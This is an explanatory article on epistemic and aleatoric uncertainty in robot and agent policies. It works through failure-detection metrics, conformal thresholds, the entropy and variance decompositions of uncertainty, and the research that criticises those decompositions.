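# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in deployed policies, and which uncertainty signals predict failure

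## What a policy is unsure about, and what counts as failure

A policy is a model that maps what it observes to actions. The controller of a robot arm is a policy, and so is a language model that browses websites or calls software tools for a user. After deployment, these systems often act with nobody checking each step, and they can fail without warning in situations that differ from their training. Engineers therefore want an uncertainty score, a number computed before or during an attempt that rises when the policy becomes less reliable, so that the system can stop or ask for help. The many existing scores measure different things, and some are only weakly related to whether the task will succeed.

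Researchers usually divide uncertainty by its source. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more training data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation that would remain even if the model matched the true process exactly.

The running example is an experiment from *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026). Lee and Har instructed a robot arm with a gripper and one fixed camera to "pick up the cup and place it in the box". The policy, π0.5, is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes images and a written instruction and outputs movements. They fine-tuned it on 50 demonstrations with a green cup, then tested it with a black cup that appeared in none of them. Each query to the policy returns an action chunk, which is a short sequence of future actions. In this experiment, a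 chunk has 16 actions of seven numbers each. The arm carries out all 16, the camera supplies a new image, and the policy generates the next chunk. Long chunks keep the motion consistent, but the arm moves without new camera input until the chunk ends.

A rollout is one complete attempt at the task. Lee and Har counted a rollout as a failure if the arm had not finished within 35 replanning steps (at most 560 actions) or if the attempt ended early for safety. This label does not distinguish an arm that drops the cup from one that is still holding it over the box when the limit arrives. A time limit also tends to make failed rollouts longer than successful ones, so a score that grows with time can look predictive. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) found that scores added up over whole rollouts flagged failures very late, mostly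 because the failed rollouts had run longer.

### What the policy outputs

Robot policies produce actions in one of three forms, and the form decides which scores anyone can compute.

Some policies output discrete tokens, as a language model does. The original version of OpenVLA, a VLA with seven billion parameters, predicts seven tokens per timestep: three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025, *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*). Each token stands for a narrow interval, or bin, in the range of one coordinate. A softmax function converts the network's raw outputs into probabilities over the bins. If the model puts 0.9 on the bin it chooses, its softmax confidence for that coordinate is 0.9. The model produces these probabilities with every action, so they require no extra computation.

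Other policies generate continuous actions by diffusion or flow matching. The network starts from random noise and transforms it into an action chunk over a series of small steps, so different noise gives a different chunk. The policy therefore represents a distribution of actions, but an engineer can only sample from it. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that flow-matching policies supply no token probabilities, so confidence scores based on those probabilities cannot be used here. The usual substitute is to draw many chunks and measure their spread, which takes time. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on one graphics processor, generating a single chunk took 68 milliseconds and scoring by the spread of 20 chunks took 583 milliseconds.

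A deterministic regression policy returns a single chunk. Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) note in *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* that a policy trained to minimise squared error learns the average of the demonstrated actions, which may be one that nobody demonstrated. If a bottle stands between the cup and the box, and half of the demonstrators pass 10 cm to its left and half 10 cm to its right, the average path runs into the bottle. The policy gives no probabilities, and repeating the query returns the same chunk, so an uncertainty score has to come from elsewhere, for example from small changes to the model's weights or from comparing the camera image with the training data.

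All three forms are in use. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) lists FAST as a discrete-token design, OFT (a later variant of OpenVLA) as regression, and the π and GR00T families as flow matching.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in the example

The bottle also illustrates aleatoric uncertainty. If demonstrators choose left and right equally often, a policy that has learned their behaviour perfectly still gives each route a probability of one half. Five thousand more demonstrations would not change that. Slippery contact is another source, since the same grip on a wet cup may hold nine times and slip the tenth. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) also attribute aleatoric uncertainty in robots to several valid ways of doing a task and to chance in physical contact.

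The black cup raises epistemic uncertainty because many different policies could fit the fifty green-cup demonstrations equally well and still reach for a black cup differently. A few demonstrations with the black cup would remove most of these differences. In practice, the two kinds of uncertainty can be told apart by adding relevant demonstrations, which reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Formulas based on entropy and on variance define the division exactly, though researchers dispute how cleanly it holds in practice.

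Neither kind amounts to failure. Of the 50 black-cup rollouts in Lee and Har's test set, 30 succeeded.

### Uncertainty about the action and about the outcome

Aleatoric and epistemic are labels for where uncertainty comes from. Uncertainty also differs in what it is about. With the bottle in the way, it may be unclear which action to take (left or right), what the action will do (the cup might slip), or whether the cup will end up in the box before time runs out.

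Imitation learning trains a policy to match the demonstrators' actions. Standard training includes no target for whether a cup will slip or the task will end well, so softmax confidence and action spread describe only the choice of action. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use token probabilities as a stand-in for the chance of success. They suggest this might work because familiar situations tend to produce both confident actions and good results, and they treat the link as something to test. Huang and colleagues instead define the target as the probability that the current rollout will eventually succeed, given everything observed so far. The gap between action and outcome is at least as wide in language-model agents, where a search tool may return stale or contradictory results. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification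 for LLM Agents*, argue that examining the model alone cannot reveal that part of the uncertainty.

High action uncertainty can be harmless. Ben-Ami and colleagues studied a simulated task in which π0.5 must put two moka pots on a stove. Sampled chunks differed in which pot they went for and from which side, so their entropy was high even though each trajectory was well determined. The researchers used this entropy to decide how soon the robot should replan, and compared it with a score that measures only the uncertainty around the selected trajectory. The robot succeeded in 75% of attempts either way, but made 14.7% fewer decisions with the trajectory score. This is only one task, but Römer, Kobras and colleagues also report brief periods of high action uncertainty in successful rollouts. They attribute these to demonstrators who differ from one another or act suboptimally, and they warn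 against using variance as a measure. If routes pass 10 cm to either side of the bottle, the standard deviation of the sampled positions is about 10 cm even if the policy follows each route to the millimetre.

The opposite case, a policy that fails while its actions look certain, is more dangerous. Lee and Har ran π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that alters familiar household tasks. In one failed rollout, the target location had moved, and the arm grasped the bowl correctly but set it down where the plate had stood in training. On the object-handling tasks with shifted positions, only 21% of rollouts succeeded, and the spread of sampled actions did not predict failure. A failed rollout had a higher peak spread than a successful one only 48% of the time. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) reports that, in policies that output tokens, many failed rollouts had low entropy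 at most timesteps and only a brief spike near the moment when things went wrong, while some successful rollouts had high entropy during harmless small adjustments. Averaging entropy over the whole rollout therefore hides the spike while still counting the harmless adjustments.

No score computed only from the first image can predict the variation in success that comes from chance during execution. Keller and colleagues ran SmolVLA, a small VLA, three times from each of 50 starting positions in ten simulated tasks. After ten rounds of fine-tuning on additional demonstrations, 44% of the variance in success came from differences between repeated runs from the same start.

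### Measuring how well a score predicts failure

An alarm goes off when the score crosses a threshold. It is a true alarm if the rollout fails and a false alarm if the rollout succeeds. Suppose the arm makes ten attempts, and the highest score in each is as follows.

| Outcome | Highest score in each rollout |
|---|---|
| Success (6) | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.60 |
| Failure (4) | 0.30, 0.55, 0.70, 0.90 |

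With a threshold of 0.50, the alarm goes off in three of the four failures, a true positive rate of 75%, and stays off in five of the six successes, a true negative rate of 83%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of these two rates, here 79%. It is useful because plain accuracy can mislead when one outcome is much more common than the other. In one of Lee and Har's simulated test sets, 97.8% of rollouts succeeded, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right 97.8% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would have been 50%, the same as random guessing.

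AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which needs no threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. A useless score gets 0.5. The table contains 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one failed and one successful rollout, and the failed rollout scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 0.875. A high AUROC does not guarantee a good alarm, because the threshold may be too high or too low. In simulated scenes with altered surroundings, Lee and Har found that one score, the distance from familiar observations, reached an AUROC of 0.948, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.682 with a threshold set on unaltered scenes.

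Calibration applies to scores meant as probabilities. If a policy reports an 80% chance of success on 50 attempts, about 40 of them should succeed. The expected calibration error groups attempts by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and success rate. If only 30 of those 50 attempts succeed, the gap is 20 points. If another 50 attempts with a stated confidence of 40% produce exactly 20 successes, their gap is zero, and the average is 10 points. Lin and colleagues stress that calibration alone proves little. A monitor that reported 60% for each of the 50 black-cup rollouts would be perfectly calibrated, since 30 succeeded, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because every rollout would have the same score. A score of 0.51 for every failure and 0.50 for every success has an AUROC of 1 but is worthless as a probability.

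Detection time is the point of the first alarm as a share of the rollout's length, so an alarm at step 14 of 35 gives 40%. Researchers average it over the failures the detector caught. This average can mislead, because a detector that flags every rollout at the first step has a perfect detection time. A detector that waits until the last step is likely to have high accuracy, but its warning comes too late to use. Römer, Kobras and colleagues combine accuracy and timing by giving a true alarm less credit the later it comes, so an alarm at 40% counts as 0.6 of a detection.

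Papers also differ on what counts as a true alarm. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) accepts an alarm at any moment of a failed rollout, even before anything has visibly gone wrong. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) requires the score to be above the threshold at or after the point where human annotators marked the onset of the failure. The looser rule credits alarms that predict a failure, but also alarms that happen to precede one by chance.

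### Where the threshold comes from

Failed rollouts are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect, so many detectors use a threshold computed from successful rollouts alone, using split conformal prediction. The engineer collects N successful calibration rollouts, records the highest score in each, and sorts these scores. For a false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is (N + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

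The surgical study used 19 rollouts and α = 0.05, so k = 20 × 0.95 = 19 and the threshold is the largest of the 19 values. If a new successful rollout comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is one in 20. With only 18 calibration rollouts, the formula still gives k = 19, but there is no nineteenth value. With 50, as in Lee and Har's simulations, k is 49 and the threshold is the second-largest value.

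The guarantee limits false alarms on successful rollouts under familiar conditions, but it does not ensure that the detector catches failures. A random number generator with its threshold set this way would meet the 5% limit and catch about 5% of failures. The guarantee does not apply to rollouts with the black cup, even successful ones, because the calibration rollouts used the green cup.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues prove a bound of this type for their detector and state that it applies only to successes. With a constant conformal threshold and target false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%, the detector caught 59% of failures and raised false alarms on 13% of successes. Their tests included altered scenes, to which the bound does not apply. They also used the same rollouts to train part of the detector and to set its threshold, which the proof strictly does not allow.

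## Splitting uncertainty by entropy and by variance

Two formulas, one based on entropy and the other on variance, split uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Both use predictions for the same observation from several plausible models, such as policies that fit the green-cup demonstrations equally well. They separate the uncertainty within each model (aleatoric) from the disagreement between models (epistemic).

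### The entropy split

A model with parameters (weights) θ takes an observation x and predicts the action y with probability p(y | x, θ). Bayesian statistics uses the training data to assign a probability to each setting of θ. This distribution, called the posterior, is higher for settings that explain the data well. The averaged prediction, p(y | x), is the mean of p(y | x, θ) over the posterior.

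The entropy of a distribution is H = −Σ p log p, summed over the possible actions. It is zero when one action has all the probability and highest when all actions are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions. Fixing θ removes uncertainty about the model, so the remaining entropy is variation that the model itself predicts. The epistemic part is the total minus the aleatoric part.

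H[p(y | x)] = E_θ H[p(y | x, θ)] + I(y; θ | x)

Here E_θ is the average over the posterior, and I is the mutual information between the action and the parameters. The mutual information measures how much, on average, learning the correct θ would reduce uncertainty about the action.

The identity follows from the definition of mutual information, which is the average of log [p(y | x, θ) / p(y | x)] over models and over the actions each model predicts. The logarithm splits into log p(y | x, θ) and −log p(y | x). The first term averages to minus the mean entropy of the individual models, which is the aleatoric part with its sign reversed. The second term does not depend on θ, so it averages to the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the sum is total minus aleatoric. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) also writes the epistemic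 part as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of each model's prediction from the averaged one. This average is never negative and is zero only when all models predict the same distribution.

### Three cases with two actions

Suppose the arm can pass the bottle on the left or right, and an engineer has many equally plausible models.

| Case | Probabilities of left / right | Total (nats) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
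|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | All models: 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Divided | Half the models: 0.99 / 0.01; the other half: 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| Wrong together | All models: 0.99 / 0.01, but the left is blocked | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The undecided models each have entropy ln 2 = 0.693, and so does their averaged prediction. Each divided model is confident, with entropy −0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 = 0.056. Their averaged prediction is still 0.5 / 0.5, so the total entropy is again 0.693 and the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.056 = 0.637.

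Total entropy therefore cannot distinguish undecided models from divided ones, although the two call for different responses. If a demonstrator goes left, Bayes' rule raises the combined weight of the left-going models from 50% to 99%, and the disagreement nearly disappears. The same demonstration leaves the weights of the undecided models unchanged, because they all gave it the same probability. The undecided models' high entropy is harmless if both routes are open.

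When the models confidently agree on a wrong action, both expected entropy and mutual information are low. Both would be just as low if the action were correct, because the formula doesn't use the correct action. Low mutual information therefore shows only that the models agree, though high mutual information is a reason to doubt a policy's action.

### Origins in active learning

In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) used the formula to choose the next data point to label, looking for the one whose label was expected to reduce uncertainty about θ the most. Computing this reduction directly requires the entropy of a distribution over a very large parameter space, and a new posterior for every candidate point and every label it might receive. But mutual information is symmetric, so learning y is expected to reduce uncertainty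 about θ by as much as learning θ would reduce uncertainty about y. They could therefore work with entropies of the output alone, which are easy to compute for a yes-or-no label.

Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) is named for how it picks points to label: it looks for those where individual models are confident but contradict one another. An earlier method picked points by total entropy, so it could choose inputs that were just noisy.

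*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) used the same difference to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in neural networks that can represent complex noise. One test used 750 training points drawn in three clusters, with noise that varied from place to place. The epistemic term was high in the gaps between clusters, where new data would help most, but total entropy did not identify these gaps.

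The names "epistemic" and "aleatoric" are accurate in the limit of unlimited data. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris, 2026) proves that as the training set grows, the mutual information falls to zero and the aleatoric term approaches the entropy of the true process. The proof assumes that the model can represent that process and that training finds the right parameters. A policy that can output only one bell curve per coordinate violates the first assumption when demonstrators pass a bottle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right.

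### The variance split

Entropy suits a short list of actions, but robot actions are often positions and angles, for which variance is easier to compute. Let μ(θ) be the mean action of the model with parameters θ, and let μ̄ be the mean over all models. The deviation of an action from the overall mean has two parts:

y − μ̄ = (y − μ(θ)) + (μ(θ) − μ̄)

Square both sides and average. The cross term vanishes, because within any one model the deviations from that model's own mean average to zero. What remains is the law of total variance:

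Var(y | x) = E_θ[Var(y | x, θ)] + Var_θ[μ(θ)]

The average variance inside the models is the aleatoric part, and the variance of their means is the epistemic part.

In the bottle example, one route is centred 10 cm to the left of the bottle (−10) and the other 10 cm to its right (+10). Along either route, the arm's sideways position has a standard deviation of 1 cm.

| Case | Within models | Between models | Total |
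|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided: every model goes left half the time | 101 cm² | 0 | 101 cm² |
| Divided: half the models always go left, half always right | 1 cm² | 100 cm² | 101 cm² |
| Wrong together: all models go left, into an obstacle | 1 cm² | 0 | 1 cm² |

Each undecided model has a mean of 0 cm, the position of the bottle, and a variance of 10² + 1² = 101 cm². Each divided model stays within about a centimetre of its own route, but the models' means lie 10 cm either side of the overall mean. Square centimetres are awkward to interpret, so Depeweg and colleagues suggest taking square roots. The divided models then have 1 cm of aleatoric and 10 cm of epistemic spread. Unlike the variances, these don't sum to the total, which is 10.05 cm.

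The same law works for policies that output tokens if applied to each token's probability. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) develops this version for classification. For the choice of left in the divided case, the aleatoric part is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, the epistemic part is 0.49² = 0.2401, and the total is 0.25.

### Where the two splits disagree

Variance depends only on means and spreads, so it can miss a disagreement about the shape of a distribution. Suppose one model passes the bottle at −10 or +10 cm with equal probability. A second model heads straight for the bottle three times in four, and otherwise swerves to −20 or +20 cm with equal probability. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 100 cm², so the epistemic variance is zero, even though the second model usually hits the bottle. Their mutual information is 0.693 nats, the maximum for two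 equally likely models, because a single action is enough to identify the model that produced it. Guilhoto and colleagues developed their method for such cases.

Entropy has the opposite weakness, since it ignores distance. If two token-based policies confidently choose different bins, their mutual information is the same whether the bins are neighbours or at opposite ends of the table, even though the disagreement may be a millimetre in the first case and half a metre in the second. Variance reflects that difference, which matters because the size of an error often determines whether a gripper closes on a cup or beside it.

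Variance is also easier to compute than entropy. The entropy of a mixture of bell curves has no closed formula, so Guilhoto and colleagues compute a lower bound on the mutual information instead. Depeweg and colleagues estimated the entropies from distances between nearby samples, but warn that this becomes difficult in many dimensions. In Lee and Har's simulations, π0.5 generated chunks of 10 actions with 7 numbers each, for a total of 70 dimensions. They use the variance split, computing the variance between models separately for each dimension and averaging the results.

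Applying the variance formula to a policy that generates actions from noise strictly requires estimating each model's mean action from many samples. With only five independent samples from each undecided model, the estimated means would scatter with a variance of about 101 / 5 = 20 cm² even if the models were identical, and that scatter would look like disagreement. Lee and Har avoid this by giving every version of the model the same starting noise, so identical models return identical chunks and score zero. They therefore measure disagreement for one draw of the noise rather than between the models' mean actions.

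### Splitting the uncertainty of an outcome

In either formula, y can be a quantity other than an action, such as the cost of running a policy. Depeweg and colleagues applied the variance split to this cost, using a learned model of how a machine responds to control. They drew M settings of the model's weights and simulated N rollouts with each. Differences in average cost between weight settings reflect uncertainty about how the machine behaves, while variation between rollouts with the same weights reflects unpredictability in the machine itself.

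They then trained policies with separate penalties for each kind of risk. On a simulated industrial plant, penalising only epistemic risk gave the best trade-off between cost and model error. On a wind turbine simulator, policies that also avoided aleatoric risk did best, which the researchers attribute to turbulence. Splitting the uncertainty was useful because the better penalty depended on the machine. However, it required a model of the machine, which a policy trained only to imitate demonstrations does not include.

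### Learning the noise from data

The variance split needs a variance from each model, but a standard regression network outputs only a mean. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, gave the network a second output, σ²(x), for the noise expected at each input. They trained both outputs with one loss:

(y − ŷ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

If the network makes large errors on some kind of input, a larger σ² shrinks the first term. The logarithm penalizes a large σ², which keeps the network from predicting large noise everywhere. For a fixed squared error, the loss is lowest when σ² equals that error, so the network learns where the data are noisy without noise labels.

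Kendall and Gal combined this with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each query so that the network behaves like a different model each time. Over 50 queries, the average of σ² gives the aleatoric uncertainty and the variance of the predictions ŷ gives the epistemic uncertainty.

To test whether the terms behave as their names suggest, they trained a network to estimate depth in photographs from the Make3D dataset. As the training set grew from a quarter of the images to half and then all of them, the mean epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 4.38 and then 2.78, while the aleatoric variance stayed near 0.5. When they tested the network trained on all the images on indoor photographs from a different dataset, its epistemic variance rose to 4.87 and its aleatoric variance was 0.46.

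A second experiment, on labelling objects in street scenes, separated the two kinds of uncertainty less clearly. On unfamiliar indoor images, the epistemic measure rose almost ninefold, from 0.00136 to 0.0118, but the aleatoric entropy also more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264. Kendall and Gal conclude that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar data, which their depth results support better than their labelling results do.

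A network that also learns to predict variance would correctly put it near 101 cm² around the average path, but that path would still run into the bottle.

### Why one trained policy has no epistemic term

Both splits average over θ. A single trained policy has only one θ, so the averaged prediction is that policy's own prediction. Total and aleatoric entropy are then equal, and their difference is zero. The variance of a single mean is also zero. Wimmer and colleagues list this among the properties that any epistemic measure should have, since a fixed distribution represents no uncertainty about itself. The zero doesn't measure how much the policy has learned, and it would be the same for the green cup and the black one.

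Drawing 2,000 action chunks from one flow-matching policy instead of 20 gives a better estimate of the within-model term, the spread inside that policy, but does not help estimate the between-model term. A learned σ² also belongs to the within-model term if the weights are fixed.

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen et al., 2021) illustrates the problem with a drawing that could be a rabbit or a duck. A network that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 may have learned that people are evenly split, or it may have been trained on too few drawings to tell. Predicting two people's answers to the same drawing jointly separates these cases. If people are split, the first answer doesn't help predict the second, but if the network only lacks data, the first answer should determine the second.

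The bottle example gives the same result numerically. Under the undecided models, the chance that two independent demonstrations in the same scene both go left is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Under the divided models, it is 0.4901, the average of 0.99² and 0.01². Subtracting 0.25 from each leaves 0 and 0.2401, which are the epistemic variances of the probability of going left.

*Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) proposes training a single network to learn these joint probabilities from pairs of outcomes for the same input. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) proves for regression that a pair-predicting model trained on one outcome per input can estimate only the total uncertainty. With several independent labels per input, *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) proves that the estimated aleatoric uncertainty matches the real one, averaged over all inputs that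 receive the same prediction. Robot demonstrations seldom provide more than one outcome for the same input, because two demonstrators would have to face the same camera image with the arm in the same position.

### Ways of approximating a distribution over models

The exact posterior can be computed only for the simplest networks, so engineers approximate it. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) surveys most of the options below.

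- Variational inference fits a simple distribution to the posterior, often an independent bell curve for each weight, and samples weights from it.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo generates a long sequence of weight settings whose distribution approaches the true posterior, at a high computing cost.
- The Laplace approximation centres a bell curve on the trained weights and sets its width from the curvature of the training loss.
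- Monte Carlo dropout treats each random pattern of switched-off units as a separate model.
- A deep ensemble consists of several networks that engineers train independently.
- SWAG (stochastic weight averaging Gaussian) fits a bell curve to the weights that one training run passes through.
- A snapshot ensemble keeps copies of the network from several points in one training run.
- Last-layer methods share most of the network and vary only its final layer.
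- Weight perturbation, which Lee and Har use, adds small random changes to the weights of a finished model.
- An epinet, which Osband and colleagues introduced, is a small added network with a random input, and each value of that input gives a different prediction.
- An evidential network directly outputs a distribution over possible predictions, so nobody has to sample models.

Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, estimate the epistemic term from a single language model without its training data. They calculate how sensitive the predicted probability is to a small change in each weight, and assume that all weights are equally uncertain and vary independently. The epistemic variance is then proportional to the sum of the squared sensitivities. A score combining this term with an aleatoric estimate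 predicted whether answers were correct with a mean AUROC of 0.63 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but was close to chance on the factual questions of TriviaQA.

Both the choice of substitute and the number of models affect the answer. Gillis and Trappenberg cite experiments in which approximations that take little compute often differed substantially from a compute-intensive reference posterior. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) note that mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of models or the number of possible outputs, whichever is smaller, and that estimates from few models tend to be too low. In the divided case, two models drawn at random agree half the time, which gives an epistemic term of zero. The average estimate is 0.32 nats with two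 models and 0.53 with five, against a true value of 0.637.

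## Where the two-part split breaks down

Both formulas measure epistemic uncertainty by how much plausible models disagree, but researchers usually define it as the uncertainty that more training data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this measure and the definition can contradict each other.

### A rule that the training data never reveal

Young's example has two regions of inputs and a hidden bit, J, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. All the training data come from one region, where every label is a fair coin flip regardless of J. The task is to predict a label in the other region, where the label always equals J.

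The two cups can stand for the two regions. Suppose demonstrators carrying a green cup pass the bottle on the left or right at random, while those carrying a black cup always pass it on the same side, which is set by a house rule. The engineer has only green-cup demonstrations, considers left and right equally likely to be the rule, and wants to predict the route for a black cup.

Without any data, left and right each have a probability of 0.5, so the total uncertainty is ln 2 = 0.693 nats. The aleatoric part is zero because anyone who knew the rule could predict the route exactly, so the mutual information between rule and route is the full 0.693 nats. Any particular sequence of lefts and rights in n green-cup demonstrations has a probability of (1/2)ⁿ under either rule, so Bayes' rule leaves both rules at 50% and the mutual information at 0.693 nats, whether n is 50 or 5 million. A single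 black-cup demonstration reveals the rule, and the mutual information drops to zero.

All of the uncertainty in this example is epistemic if epistemic uncertainty is defined as mutual information, but none of it is if the term means uncertainty that more training data would remove. Under the second definition, the two-part split has to count the uncertainty as aleatoric, even though the aleatoric term is zero. Guilhoto and colleagues' proof that mutual information falls to zero with unlimited data does not resolve this conflict, because it assumes that training finds the right parameters, and green-cup demonstrations contain no information about the parameter in this example.

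Young's remedy is to specify which data one could collect. That divides epistemic uncertainty in two.

| Kind of uncertainty | Example | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Which side a demonstrator picks with a green cup | Nothing |
| Sample-reducible epistemic | How often demonstrators go left with a green cup, after only a few demonstrations | More demonstrations of the same kind |
| Mechanism-reducible epistemic | Which side the rule requires for a black cup | Demonstrations from a different source, here with a black cup |

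A single epistemic score does not tell an engineer whether to record more of the same demonstrations or different ones.

Young accepts that the two definitions agree if "more data" means any data, including black-cup demonstrations, but points out that in practice people usually assume more of the same kind of data. Active-learning systems respond to high epistemic scores by sampling more from the usual source. Researchers also validate epistemic scores by showing that the scores shrink as the training set grows, as Kendall and Gal did for depth estimation. This test cannot detect uncertainty about situations that the growing dataset never covers.

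The contradiction is exact only if the training data contain no black cup. If one demonstration in 1,000 has a black cup, the chance that a dataset of n demonstrations contains none is 0.999ⁿ, and the expected mutual information is 0.693 times that chance. This gives 0.66 nats after 50 demonstrations, 0.42 after 500 and 0.005 after 5,000. For a version with noisy labels, Young proves that the amount of data needed grows in inverse proportion to the share from the second region. More of the same data would eventually resolve uncertainty about a rare situation, but a robotics team with a few hundred demonstrations may never collect enough.

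An observation can also turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a hidden bit and an outcome are independent coin flips. Knowing the bit doesn't help predict the outcome, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. A sensor then shows that the two are equal. The outcome is still a coin flip to anyone who doesn't know the bit, but the bit now determines it, so the same 0.693 nats of uncertainty are now epistemic. Young found a milder effect in a numerical test with two hypotheses about a curve. The hypotheses agreed over the range of the training data but differed in how strongly the curve varies beyond it. The mutual information for a point outside that range rose from 0.0115 nats with two training points to 0.0145 with 32.

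Calibration checks do not reveal the missing knowledge either. Across many workplaces with different rules, predicting a 50% chance that a black cup goes left is perfectly calibrated. Testing black cups in a single workplace would immediately reveal the gap, but it would also supply the missing observation.

### Ignorance and conflict between hypotheses

Wimmer and colleagues object to mutual information itself. They compare two states of belief, which the bottle example can illustrate. An engineer who knows nothing about the demonstrators' habits might consider every frequency of going left, from 0% to 100%, equally likely. A better-informed engineer knows that all demonstrators take the same side, but not which side. The uncertainties, in bits (logarithms to base 2), are as follows.

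| What the engineer knows | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the frequency | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Everyone takes the same side | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

When measured by mutual information, epistemic uncertainty is lower for the engineer who knows less. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance. Total entropy is the same in both states of knowledge, as it was for the undecided and divided models.

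The ranking makes sense for choosing the next data point, which was Houlsby and colleagues' purpose. The better-informed engineer learns everything from one demonstration, while the other engineer's beliefs shift only a little. But mutual information can fail to warn that a policy is unprepared for a situation, because it can be low when the policy knows almost nothing.

Wimmer and colleagues also question whether the two parts should add up to the total. Before any learning, an ideal measure would put both total and epistemic uncertainty at their maximum. If both use the same scale, the aleatoric part must then be zero, even if the task is noisy. In practice, the aleatoric term is an estimate of the true noise from models that may still be wrong. In three of their four experiments on training-set size, this estimate started high and fell as the set grew, although the noise in the data had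 not changed.

Evidential networks output a distribution over predictions directly. *Position* (2025) cites analyses showing that the regularisation strength, which the engineer chooses, tightly controls their epistemic estimates. The estimates are therefore meaningful only for comparing one input with another.

### Measured entanglement

If the epistemic and aleatoric terms captured different sources of uncertainty, they would not always rise and fall together. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) computed both terms for photographs from ImageNet, a large image-labelling dataset, using twelve methods of producing multiple predictions, including ensembles and dropout. The rank correlation between the two terms was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods, where 1 means that they rank the images identically and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.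 On CIFAR-10, a smaller image dataset, the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of the methods.

Some correlation is unavoidable, since ambiguous photographs are also rarer in ImageNet's training data. To estimate how much, Mucsányi and colleagues compared the models' epistemic estimates with the disagreement among human annotators, and found a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found that an ordinary network's confidence and a measure of distance from the training data had a correlation of only 0.15. The distance measure was the best at detecting corrupted images, but it was also the only score tuned on corruptions of the severity tested. Its advantage disappeared at the next level of severity.

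De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* that a high correlation between epistemic and aleatoric estimates does not by itself prove that the split has failed. If the true uncertainties are correlated, good estimates must be too. They therefore varied one source at a time, training on 1% to 100% of the data to change epistemic uncertainty and randomly swapping up to 100% of the labels to change aleatoric uncertainty. They used the loss of accuracy to measure how much the true uncertainty had changed.

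Ideally, each estimate has a correlation of 1 with its own source and 0 with the other. The uncertainty disentanglement error is the average distance of the four correlations from these ideals. Using total uncertainty for both estimates could give a correlation of 1 in all four cases, for an error of (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. Averaged over four datasets, the entropy split had errors between 0.36 and 0.46, depending on how the researchers produced the set of models. A version of Kendall and Gal's learned-noise method adapted to classification had errors between 0.51 and 0.73, which is worse than using total uncertainty for both estimates.

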